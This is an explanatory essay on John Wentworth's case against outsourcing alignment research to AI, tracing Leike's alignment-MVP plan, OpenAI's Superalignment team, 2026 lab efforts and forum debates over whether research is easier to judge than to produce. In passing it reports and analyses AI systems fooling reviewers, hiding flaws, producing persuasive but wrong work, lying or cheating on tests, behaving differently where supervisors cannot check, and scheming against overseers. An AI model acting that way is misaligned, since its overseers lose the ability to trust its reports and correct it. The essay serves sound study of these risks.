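# John Wentworth's "Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?" and the debate over automated alignment research

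## The plan to have AI systems do alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, reliably do what their developers and users intend. In automated alignment research, AI systems do most or all of this work. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, are trying to build AI that can do it, partly because they fear AI will improve faster than human researchers can learn to control it.

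On 9 March 2023 John Wentworth published a short essay against counting on this plan, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* Wentworth is an independent researcher who works mostly on the theory behind alignment and posts as johnswentworth on LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the field's discussion. He argues, very roughly, that people who hand alignment research to an AI without understanding alignment would be like a client who hires an expert without knowing enough to judge the work. The simplest of the many schemes he had in mind was to train a language model further, with human feedback, until it produced alignment research.

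Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, had argued for a version of this idea through 2022, and OpenAI had made it part of its official plan.

### Human feedback and its limit

The plan grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it a lot of knowledge but does not make it follow instructions. Developers then show people several of its answers to the same request and ask which is best. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Developers use its scores to train the language model further, so that it more often gives the kinds of answers people prefer.

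This worked very well by the standards of 2022. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, published on 24 August 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had trained this way, to those of an ordinary language model 100 times its size. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to train the original GPT-3. InstructGPT still made things up and sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, and the three researchers called it quite far from fully aligned.

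They were more worried about a limit of RLHF itself, which relies on people being able to tell whether an answer is good. People can judge a short summary or a recipe, but they are less reliable when the model's task is to find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. A model that learns from the approval of people who cannot check its work may learn to tell them what they want to hear.

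Human feedback was the first of three pillars in OpenAI's plan. The second was to train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. For example, someone who has not read a book will struggle to judge a summary of it, but can do much better with an AI's summaries of the separate chapters. OpenAI had also trained a model to criticise its own answers, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. OpenAI hoped that people could use AI help to judge a harder task, use those judgements to train a better AI, and then repeat the process with still harder tasks. Leike called this recursive reward modelling. The third pillar, and the one most relevant to Wentworth's essay, was to train AI systems to do alignment research.

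### Leike's case for an "alignment MVP"

OpenAI planned to hand over the research because, it admitted, nobody knew a method of alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and finding one was probably very hard. Leike had once thought the task was to find such a method, but the rise of language models changed his mind.

On 5 December 2022 he set out a more modest goal in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He borrowed the software term "minimal viable product" (MVP), which means the simplest version of a product that is already useful. An alignment MVP would be an AI just good enough at alignment research, and just trustworthy enough, to make more progress than people make without it. Instead of having to work out how to align every future system, people would have to align this one, which would then help them align its successor, and so on.

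The plan depends on its first step, and Leike gave several reasons to think that step easier than aligning a general-purpose AI that acts in the world like a chief executive. A research assistant has to outperform people in only a few fields and can be ignorant of biology or politics. It needs no internet connection, long-term memory or goals of its own. It can also be expensive or slow to run safely, since it does not compete with less careful products in a market. It does not have to be perfectly honest, or volunteer every flaw it knows of in a proposal, provided people have some other way to find the flaws. Leike said researchers should mistrust its output anyway and discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate.

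That rule depends heavily on evaluation. Leike argued that judging research is much easier than producing it, in alignment as in many other fields, so a few people could supervise a great deal of machine work. OpenAI's plan relied on the same claim. Its researchers would spend less and less time producing research and more time reviewing what AI systems had produced, until the systems did almost all the cognitive labour. Wentworth's essay challenges this premise more than any other, because a reviewer has to know what a good result looks like.

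Leike also thought the approach would let researchers learn by trial and error. For that they need a system that works at least a little and a way to measure whether a change has improved it. He proposed to train research assistants and score them by how much alignment researchers liked their output, much as OpenAI had used human labellers' preferences to score InstructGPT's answers. He knew about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimises it hard enough, but he thought a flawed measure could still be useful for a while, until researchers found a better one. How long it stays useful depends on the researchers noticing when it has gone bad.

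The rest of Leike's optimism came from language models. A few years earlier, many people had expected advanced AI to come from agents trained from scratch in games. Such agents would pursue simple scores and know almost nothing about human values. Language models knew a great deal about what people care about, and they were surprisingly easy to train to behave better. Much alignment work also consists of reading and writing text or code, which Leike expected language models to eventually do better than people. He cautioned against reading too much into the early successes, because the systems of 2022 were less capable than their supervisors and the real difficulty had not started yet.

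### The objections Leike answered

Most day-to-day alignment work looks like ordinary machine learning, with researchers writing code, training models and studying the results. An AI that could do this work could therefore also do the research that makes AI more capable, and progress might speed up just when alignment researchers needed more time. Leike agreed that this made the path hard to navigate. But he thought machine learning researchers would almost certainly automate their own work as soon as they could, whatever alignment researchers did. If he was right, choosing not to automate alignment research would only keep it at human speed while the rest of machine learning accelerated.

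Leike saw another advantage in automation. In 2022 alignment research was short of skilled people, and a company could not quickly hire more. Once AI does much of the research, a company can speed up alignment work by moving computing power to it from other projects when its safety methods look inadequate. He thought it would be much easier to ask for more computing power than to ask colleagues to stop work they were excited about.

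Others feared that any AI able to do good alignment research would already be too dangerous to run. Researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since long before language models, held that such research takes creative, goal-directed planning, and that a system good at such planning could use it against its overseers. Leike replied with the example of an AI that takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof or a counterexample, which seems both useful and fairly safe. A simple program can check every proof, so nobody has to trust the AI, and the results would speed up any alignment work that rests on formal mathematics. The example is good but unrepresentative, because a program can check very little alignment research from start to finish.

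A further worry was that a model might learn a goal in training that matches the intended one on familiar tasks but not on new ones. Leike's answer again relied on evaluation. He thought that if developers had a trustworthy way to score the model's behaviour in the new situation, they could catch the mismatch as it happened and retrain the model.

The three researchers acknowledged that OpenAI's plan could fail. AI assistants might amplify small biases in the evaluations they helped with, and the hardest parts of alignment might have little to do with training signals. They also allowed that the weakest AI able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless someone had properly aligned it first, in which case the plan could never get started. Leike added that the research would need close scrutiny, because an AI that helps design its successors has a way to gain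 power over people.

### Superalignment

Four months after Wentworth's essay, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist. The team meant to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

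Wentworth's essay predates OpenAI's Superalignment team, so it was not a reply to the team's plan, as people sometimes assume, but its argument does apply to it. OpenAI wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than they are. To address this, the team planned to use AI to help evaluate other AI systems and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for its traces inside the model. They would then test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether their methods caught them. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from later that month, discusses the plan and its difficulties at length. In another podcast interview, with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike said the field at last had "a real angle of attack on the problem".

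The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI no longer had a separate superalignment team and was folding its work into the company's other research groups. Leike said on leaving that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership, and he accused the company of neglecting safety culture in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). On 21 May, Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled the 20% commitment. By late August, Schulman and Wu, Leike's two co-authors on the 2022 plan, had also left, according to Fortune. These events show that a company can announce this kind of project and then lose the people meant to carry it out, but they are little evidence about whether the plan could have worked, because OpenAI stopped well before the four years were up.

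Leike now works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and his team there studies how to align an automated alignment researcher. In January 2026 he wrote *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him making the same distinction: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." In his own article, he acknowledged that reinforcement learning had become far more important than anyone could be sure it would in 2022, and that some of the early models trained heavily with it had lied or cheated on tests.

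### The labs' plans in 2026

OpenAI is still pursuing the goal. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), it reported that it had reached its target of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. In the six months before publication, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

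The same article has some bearing on Leike's hope that companies would shift computing power towards alignment. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, for security reasons, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. So computing power does move easily, but OpenAI does not separate safety work from other work in its figures, and they give no reason to think that alignment gets the surplus by default.

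Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, gave what may be the best current reason for automating alignment research in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He thinks the central difficulty in alignment is knowing how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. No satisfactory theory of this exists, and he doubts that people can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI's main check, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, is becoming less reliable as models improve. He says the company's first priority is to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment. He also believes that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he wants slowdowns alongside the research.

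Anthropic's reasoning, some of which Leike helped write, is closer to his own from 2022. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), he and his co-authors observe that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. Working on well-specified problems leaves researchers less time for the vaguer, riskier questions that most need human judgement. They therefore built AI agents, called automated alignment researchers (AARs), to take over the well-specified problems. An AAR costs about $22 an hour to run, and in principle thousands of them could do months of human research in a few hours.

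These agents have much more freedom than the assistant Leike described in 2022. They propose their own ideas, write and run code, train models and share results with one another, so they lack some of the safety margin he expected from a narrow, passive system. But they can run whole experiments, and their first results were strong, though only on problems that a computer could score.

Most alignment research is fuzzier than the problem Anthropic gave the AARs, which was how a weak model can usefully train a stronger one. That problem is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that if the agents find methods that work across many fields, developers could use those methods to train AARs to evaluate this fuzzier work, such as the choice of a research project. The company also expects that the main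 bottleneck in alignment research could shift from producing ideas to evaluation. In a later report, Anthropic considered a time when Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers and might align its stronger successors directly. The people in charge would then have to decide whether to trust the work of a system that knew more about the subject than they did.

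## Wentworth's argument that an ignorant client cannot outsource

Wentworth opens with "The Expert", a comedy sketch about a business meeting. A client wants seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this. On a flat sheet, no three lines can all be perpendicular to one another, and green ink does not make red lines. After a minute of explanation, the client concludes that the job is possible in principle.

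Wentworth thinks this is what happens by default when people delegate thinking that they could not do themselves. With luck, the expert works out what the client needs, ignores the rest of the request and does a decent job. But the expert may guess her needs wrong, or both may wrongly believe they understand each other. Or the expert may give her something that looks right and hide its faults, which is presumably profitable.

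His argument about AI comes down to four premises:

1. When people delegate thinking that they could not do themselves, the main limit on the result is their own ignorance of the subject.
2. It takes some expertise to pick out a real expert. With an AI, the client has to pick which behaviour to prompt for or to reward in training.
3. Clients who fail for lack of understanding tend not to notice that they have failed, so they cannot fix the problem by trial and error.
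4. Making the AI a more capable or more honest expert does little about any of this.

Wentworth therefore expects that people who outsource alignment research without understanding it will usually fail, though he allows for exceptions.

### What the failure would look like

In Wentworth's main example, someone gets a plan from GPT, OpenAI's language model, and asks it whether they will be happy with the outcome if they follow the plan. Wentworth has in mind GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text, so the model predicts what would probably follow such a question on the internet. Its answer is neither its best guess about whether people will be happy nor an attempt to fool them. A colleague with tools for looking inside the model confirms that it is just predicting text. Their boss is relieved that the AI is not lying and decides to trust the answer.

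The colleague's inspection was accurate but did not help, because nobody asked whether the model's words had anything to do with the plan's consequences. Wentworth compares this to inspecting an old-fashioned, hand-coded AI, finding a variable labelled "will_kill_humans" set to 99% false, and concluding that the program will not kill anyone.

Wentworth guessed that at least 30% of the people who hoped to outsource alignment would spot this particular mistake, and he expected the real failures to be more subtle. The example shows what he means, but it is not evidence that such failures are common, and the essay contains no real case of someone trying to outsource alignment research and failing.

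The example also illustrates the problem of choosing an expert. The user thinks they have hired an adviser, who might be honest or dishonest, but they have hired a text predictor. Wentworth takes the general point from what Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, calls the design paradox. A company whose managers lack taste cannot make beautiful products simply by hiring a great designer, because the managers will not recognise one. They cannot judge a designer's portfolio, and awards and past jobs depend more on fashion and connections than on ability. Wentworth therefore thinks the sketch is too optimistic, since its client already has a competent and honest expert. He expects a clueless client to be at least as likely to hire someone equally clueless, or someone happy to hide the problems.

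In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the people who rate the answers are in the client's position. If they cannot tell expert writing about alignment from a confident imitation, their ratings will not reliably favour the expert. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, a later post that tries to answer this worry, summarises it as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that an AI that learns from people who do not know how to do the research will repeat their bad ideas.

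For the same reason, Wentworth was unimpressed by more elaborate schemes for automating alignment, such as having several copies of a model discuss the problem. These schemes might produce a better expert, but the client would know no more than before.

His premise about trial and error most directly threatens Leike's plan, which relied on researchers improving their AI assistants step by step. Researchers cannot fix problems they do not notice. But Wentworth overstates the conclusion. He says that failing and not noticing tend to go together, though not always, and then calls the problem "inherently unsolvable by iteration". Clients can fix the failures they do notice. The failures they miss may still ruin the project, depending on how many there are and how bad they are.

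### Better interfaces, and better clients

Many apparent user errors are design errors, and Wentworth considers whether better design could help here too. His example is a bomber whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by accident until someone attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever. Similarly, a language model's interface could look less like a chat with a person, or could introduce each answer as the output of a network given the preceding text.

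He expected this to add a fair amount of value, within limits. Some ideas only make sense to people who have already learned several others, and no screen layout can change that. More importantly, the designer has to know which mistakes to prevent. In the GPT example, the designer must already know that people are likely to misread the answer in that way. So the project needs an alignment expert who also knows about interfaces or works closely with someone who does.

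He therefore mainly advised people who hope to outsource alignment to learn more about it themselves. He thought even partial knowledge would help. A boss who had thought about ways for AI to go wrong other than deception would be more likely to catch the mistake about GPT, though the chance would still be uncomfortably low.

The expertise he had in mind is narrower than what most people in the field would call alignment expertise. It is knowledge of how to align AI much smarter than people, as opposed to tricks that work on current models but that most people expect to fail on smarter ones. An engineer who trains chatbots might have very little of it. *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth's December account of his own research strategy, gives an idea of what he considers hard. He hoped to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction well enough that researchers could reliably read an AI's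 internal concepts, find a good target among them, and point the AI's own search for solutions at it.

Wentworth did not expect anyone to master alignment soon, since nobody has a much smarter AI to test ideas on. But if the client's understanding is the bottleneck, a small improvement in it is worth more than a large one elsewhere.

### People delegate work they cannot do all the time

Commenters on the post most often objected that the argument proves too much, since most office work consists of people doing intellectual work for someone else, and it mostly goes fine. Wentworth answered that in the large majority of cases at least one of three things is true: the person delegating could have done the work, the real aim is to look good to non-experts, or the product is fairly standard. A simple will is standard, and so is much of medicine. Patients are easy to fool with placebos, but doctors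 have at least some idea of what should work and can tell, to some extent, when another doctor is getting it wrong.

Alignment research, or at least the part Wentworth cares about, is none of these. It is new work, and no established profession exists to catch the errors.

One commenter pointed out that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone and that nobody at the top of Boeing could design a whole modern plane. Wentworth replied that a leader needs to be able to do any single piece of the work, down to the standard parts, but not all of the work. He thought that Steve Jobs basically could do any piece and Cook cannot, and that this is a major reason why Apple has not had another product as important as the iPhone. Boeing has nobody like Jobs, so he expected its planes to be much worse than they could be in many ways.

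This reply concedes a lot. Boeing's planes may be far from the best possible, but they fly, and an alignment method as dependable as an ordinary airliner would be a huge success. Wentworth could fairly say that aviation got there by learning from many crashes, which alignment researchers may not be able to do with superintelligence. But then his argument would depend mostly on the lack of safe feedback, and less on the client's ignorance.

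Wentworth also offered an example from his own family. His uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write a simple app for keeping track of customers, and it came out slow and full of bugs. Another commenter objected that you do not need to know how to program to see that an app is slow. Wentworth agreed and said that his uncle had noticed, but that his uncle could not tell which developers were competent and could not afford to pay one after another to build the whole app until he found a good one. Wentworth also doubted that his uncle knew how much better the app could have been. The story supports Wentworth's point about choosing experts, but it is a poor example of a client who fails without noticing.

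The commenter who had brought up Apple and Boeing also thought Wentworth had picked the wrong client. The people using an AI's ideas about alignment would be AI researchers and engineers, not random members of the public who could not judge them. Those researchers and engineers read papers from other labs every week, and some of those papers are also wrong or irrelevant. A supporter of automation added that non-experts work productively with experts all the time, and that the video is a parody.

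In the thread, Wentworth was fairly confident that the sketch shows something real and common, and that outsourcing alignment research to AI is a central example of it. He conceded that he was less sure he had correctly explained how it works.

A later LessWrong reviewer thought the essay was not charitable enough and questioned its premise that a better expert would not help. The reviewer suggested that developers could train an AI to explain its answers in the way most useful to the listener, so that the expert gradually educates the client. But the reviewer worried that an AI that explains familiar subjects well might not explain alignment research well, and that people who know little about alignment would have trouble testing whether it does. A reckless lab might also ask its AI for advice and follow whatever reckless plan it suggested. The reviewer thought a very cautious lab could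 still benefit from the approach by moving one step at a time and thinking hard about each proposal. The lab would also need strong protection against an AI that deceives better than people can detect, which nobody yet knows how to build.

### Would human researchers do any better?

If people cannot recognise good alignment research, they will not recognise it when other people produce it either. One commenter argued that if human incompetence dooms a plan to outsource alignment to AI, it also dooms a plan for humans to solve alignment themselves, so it gives no reason to prefer either plan.

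When someone else made much the same point, Wentworth answered that people can learn. If humans do not understand alignment well enough to outsource it today, they cannot solve it today either. But as they work on the problem they come to understand it better, and then they can delegate more of it. On this view, human research now is partly preparation for using AI later. But Wentworth does not show that people have to do the research themselves to learn from it. They might learn a good deal by studying an AI's work closely, as students learn from textbooks they could not have written.

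The person Wentworth was answering suggested that researchers who cannot yet check whether an AI is aligned might still be able to judge an AI's proposals for how to check it. Wentworth asked this person to imagine the client from the sketch trying the same thing. Instead of learning about lines and geometry, she would hire someone to work out how to check the lines and then check that person's plan. He thought she should stop inventing cleverer plans and draw some lines on paper.

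The commenter had tried a small version of the idea with ChatGPT, using the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to get an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check it, for example that a thief has tampered with a security camera. The commenter pasted in about eight paragraphs describing the problem, asked for solutions, and then asked how a hostile AI could defeat them. ChatGPT did both, but by the commenter's account none of the ideas were new. Another reader thought this illustrated Wentworth's point exactly. The test does show that an AI in 2023 could produce ideas and objections, which is useful for brainstorming, but not that anyone could use it to find a solution.

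Another participant defended Wentworth by saying that people who want AI to solve alignment are usually trying to avoid the hard problems themselves, and so haven't thought about them very deeply. The supporter of automation who had called the video a parody rejected this description. This supporter wanted people to work on alignment directly now, partly to be better at automating it later, and expected alignment researchers to be central to the automation effort. That position is very close to Wentworth's advice.

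The same supporter also made the best short argument against the essay: if today's alignment researchers would succeed given a lot more time, they are reasonably likely to succeed given a lot of roughly human-level AIs. The supporter acknowledged that this could fail if future research needs skills so different that today's best researchers could not assess it. It could also fail because some work has to happen in sequence, so extra assistants do not always help, though AIs could also speed up each step. The argument also depends on today's researchers being on course to succeed, which Wentworth doubts.

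In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He argues that they work on easy problems rather than ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He explains this with two invented newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, and gets some small but tangible results. Funders keep paying Bob because they can easily see that he is making progress on something but can hardly measure whether it matters.

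If Wentworth is right, human research already suffers from something like the client's problem, a claim he did not make in the 2023 post. He also thinks people flinch from the hard problems and then find excuses, such as that their work will help with near-term AI, which will hopefully solve the rest. But he mostly assumes that the field is searching in the wrong place, and Alice and Bob are not evidence for this. One reviewer replied that much of this "streetlighting" is a sensible preference for problems that people can make progress on.

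### Slop

In January 2025 Wentworth restated his worry in an essay against AI control research, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are scheming (deliberately deceiving their overseers to pursue their own goals). He thought slop, work that looks good at first glance but is wrong, was more likely than scheming to lead to disaster. Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) quotes his account at length.

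A lab builds an AI that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align superintelligence. The AI produces slop. The team cannot test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and its members have only worked on aligning near-term AI, so they do not see what is wrong. The lab believes it has solved the problem, adopts the false solution and lets the AI improve itself further. If anyone notices the mistake, they notice it too late.

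This is the client's mistake with much higher stakes, and it can happen even if the AI is not hostile. A commenter under Demski's post thought the story contradicted itself, because if the AI's safety ideas sound good but do not work, its ideas for improving itself should fail in the same way. On this view, an AI that produces slop is too weak to turn itself into a superintelligence.

Demski replied that a lab can quickly test the short-term effects of a self-improvement idea. It can discard the many ideas that fail and train the AI on the results, so the AI may become quite good at this kind of work. Long-term effects are harder to check, and the dangerous ideas are those that seem to work but cause trouble later. This answers the objection as long as short-term tests are enough to keep making AI more capable. It also means that the story depends on a difference in feedback between the two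 kinds of research, not on the AI being bad at everything.

The commenter thought the danger itself was plausible, and expected people to learn how to build superintelligence before they learned how to align it, because builders can use trial and error. But the commenter thought it hardly mattered whether an AI assistant failed by producing slop or by admitting that it did not know. Demski thought it mattered a good deal, since a lab might stop if its own AI told it that the problem was unsolved. He conceded that this would not help with a lab too confident to care what its AI said.

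## Whether research is easier to judge than to produce

Slop is dangerous mainly to people who cannot recognise it, and Leike's plan assumed that alignment researchers usually would, since they only have to judge the AI's work, not produce it. Many everyday examples support this idea. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a talk from shortly before Wentworth's essay, said that it is much easier to see who is winning a match than to play well, and much easier to choose a smartphone than to build one.

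The debate conflates at least three claims under the usual slogan, "verification is easier than generation": that judging a piece of research takes less skill and effort than producing it, that judging research is easy, and, most demanding, that reviewers will accept almost no bad work. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false. Checking a 300-page proof is easier than finding it, but few people can check it, and those few sometimes miss a mistake.

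### Convincing reviewers and fooling them

Wentworth had argued about this in 2022 with Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. They were commenting on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), which proposed the alignment MVP. Wentworth objected that training an AI to write alignment strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. He said evaluation is not easier than generation when Goodhart's law is the main problem.

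Christiano thought this depended on the field. In his view, people in mathematics, physics and computer science can recognise good work far more easily than they can produce it, often even without a formal statement to check. In other fields, where everything rests on complicated judgements, the gap is small. He put alignment in the middle, with large differences between its branches. Joe Carlsmith later built *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) partly around such differences.

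Wentworth replied that the easy fields all have precise definitions that hold up under pressure. Alignment does not have them yet, and he sees finding them as the point of his kind of theoretical work. Christiano answered that good definitions are also easier to recognise than to come up with. This is a good answer to the claim that judging is as hard as producing, but it does not show whether reviewers would recognise the right definitions reliably enough for us to depend on them.

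One commenter pointed out that human researchers also need research to be easier to judge than to produce, since otherwise they could solve alignment and still fail to convince anyone that their solution was worth using. The LessWrong reviewer who found Wentworth's 2023 essay uncharitable made a similar point, and complained that the essay does not fully address the main reason people hope outsourcing will work, which is that evaluation is easier. The reviewer argued that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so even a client who knows little can benefit from an expert. If that were mostly false, the reviewer thought, marketplaces of ideas would not work at all, and correct solutions would be no more persuasive than incorrect ones.

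Another participant in the 2022 thread feared that people would be too easy to convince. Informal arguments often look good but contain hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy and cryptography shows. Reviewers can keep looking for flaws, but it is unclear how they would know when it is safe to stop and run the AI.

Someone replied that it is clearly easier to recognise a good encryption system than to design one, and easier to recognise an attack than to invent it. The first commenter answered with the example of AES, an encryption standard used worldwide. Designing AES, the commenter argued, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had already spent learning what makes such a system good, including which attacks to worry about, and even then nobody had a proof that it was secure.

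That is only a rough guess, but it includes work that the sudoku example leaves out. Experts can assess a new cipher fairly quickly because other people spent decades finding out how ciphers fail. Alignment researchers have done much less of this groundwork for AI smarter than people, so they may have to do most of it before judging becomes easy.

### Counting the proposals that look good

A commenter tried to put Wentworth's worry into numbers. Consider every possible string of 10,000 bits, enough for a couple of hundred words of plain text. Suppose that 2^200 of these strings are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of those are correct. If an AI picks one of the promising proposals at random, the chance that it is correct is

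2^100 / 2^200 = 2^-100,

or about one in 10^30. Selecting harder for looks does not help, because every proposal in the pool already looks good. The AI needs some separate pull towards the truth, strong enough to cut the pool in half 100 times.

Wentworth made a more general version of the argument using ten-page documents. He argued that each additional complicated requirement rules out all but a tiny fraction of the candidates, so documents that look good and are good must be vastly rarer than documents that only look good.

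Christiano thought this argument applied equally to human work. If it were sound, almost anything a person wrote in order to look like good alignment work would be persuasive and wrong, and he thought there was only some truth in that. The argument's conclusion also didn't depend on how clever the author was, which suggested to him that it left out what matters. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the work to sociopathic humans. Fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work if the review is short, but he expected that good work would quickly become easier if the review is long and equally well-informed critics are pointing out holes.

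Longer reviews should also shrink the pool of proposals that pass. A participant asked whether all 2^200 proposals would survive a week of study by someone like Christiano. Another suggested that perhaps 2^300 would pass in a training loop, 2^250 after Christiano had thought for a day, 2^200 after a month and 2^150 after five years. If 2^100 proposals are correct, a random survivor of five years of scrutiny would still have only a 2^-50 chance of being correct, or about one in a quadrillion. All these numbers are made up, so they show why the size of the pool matters but don't measure how many wrong proposals real experts would pass.

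Wentworth replied to the comparison with humans that people do not have to rely on the finished proposal alone. They can see, at least to some extent, how they arrived at it, so they can trust the process as well as the output. Someone who explains their thinking well can share some of that process with an attentive audience. An AI probably thinks very differently from people, and Wentworth expected that faking a human-looking line of thought would be easier for it than actually following one.

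This explains why the argument might not apply to human research, though people can also trust their own bad reasoning. It also makes the counting much less important, because nobody writes proposals by drawing them at random from everything a reviewer would like. Whether an AI's proposals are correct depends on how it produces them. The commenter who supplied the original numbers agreed that an AI that worked like the most truthful human researchers would mostly produce correct ideas.

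Someone else suggested training the AI to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for impressing reviewers. That would remove the pressure Wentworth was worried about. But the AI would copy the mistakes of today's researchers, and it could still have goals of its own.

### How many bad proposals get through

Leike joined the thread and agreed that people would eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He said his plan needed reviewers to have high precision (the share of accepted proposals that are good) much more than high recall (the share of good proposals that they accept). If reviewers reject many good proposals, a lab can use more computing power to generate more of them, but it cannot fix an accepted bad proposal that way.

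Suppose an AI writes 2,000 research proposals, of which 100 (5%) are good. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time, accepting 90% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones, would accept 90 good proposals and 190 bad ones, so only 32% of what they accept would be good. If they accepted only 1% of the bad proposals, they would accept 90 good ones and 19 bad ones, and 83% of what they accept would be good.

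Even 83% would be alarming if the lab planned to rely entirely on one proposal. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' error rate stays fixed. The rate may rise if the lab uses their verdicts to train the AI, because this rewards the kinds of bad proposals that reviewers wrongly approve. Wentworth's point about Goodhart's law applies most strongly to this kind of training.

Leike said that RLHF should be enough for the alignment MVP if people could reject essentially all bad proposals. He thought this unlikely, but did not rule it out for the first AI systems that could do useful alignment research. He instead hoped, more modestly, that people with AI assistants would be better at judging proposals than at producing them.

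In his 2023 talk he explained that if an AI assistant points to a line of code and gives an input that makes it fail, people can check the bug much more easily than they could have found it. An assistant that finds flaws in alignment research could help in the same way, as long as people can confirm each flaw once they see it. For harder research he again relied on recursive reward modelling, but admitted it would be very hard to know when to trust the assistants. An AI might also recognise which tasks were too hard for its supervisors to check and behave differently on those.

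He also described a way to measure whether the help works. Researchers take an AI's answer and add a subtle flaw. They show evaluators either the original or the flawed version, with or without an AI assistant, and see whether the evaluators find the flaw. This tests Wentworth's doubt more directly than examples about smartphones do, because it measures how often evaluators miss bad work. But the planted flaws have to resemble the ones that matter, and researchers can't plant a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of. Leike also acknowledged that in OpenAI's own experiment, people had sometimes planted flaws that were not difficult to find.

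### Refrigerators and NP

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where a "delta" is a small difference in belief that explains many larger disagreements. His best guess was that Christiano expects delegation to work because he thinks solutions are generally easy to check. Wentworth thinks checking is usually hard, in AI and in other fields.

For example, Wentworth expects that if he picked a random thing in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in some way he had not noticed and would happily have paid to fix. Since buyers do not notice such problems, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He later gave the example of a desk and screen that make him hold his neck at a bad angle. He adjusts without thinking, his neck hurts hours later, and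 it takes some work to find out why.

A commenter objected that it is still much easier to tell that a chair is comfortable than to make a comfortable chair. People can tell that a bottle holds water or that a grinder grinds pepper without knowing how to make either. Wentworth agreed that buyers can usually outsource whatever they can easily check, but he argued that the easy checks leave out some of the things that matter.

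In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he had also argued against the intuition from computer science that solutions are easier to check than to find. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this belief is little evidence about other problems.

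In some cases checking is clearly harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no general method can tell whether any given program will stop. One reply was that a judge doesn't need such a method, because the judge can reject any doubtful program and ask for another. In Leike's terms, the judge gives up recall to protect precision. That works as long as the judge can tell which cases are doubtful, but an author trying to fool the judge will look for cases that seem clear but aren't.

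Wentworth uses the refrigerator example to explain why he thinks many practical problems do not fit into NP. To put "which refrigerator is best for me?" into NP, he would need to write a program that could check an answer against his own long-term values, and he has no idea how to do this. A mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best would not help either, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were right.

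Some commenters replied that this has little to do with NP, which is a class of precisely stated problems. Nobody has stated the refrigerator problem precisely, so more computing power would not help. That objection seems right, but it does not refute Wentworth's practical point. If researchers cannot say exactly what they want from an aligned AI, a proof about it may rest on the wrong assumptions.

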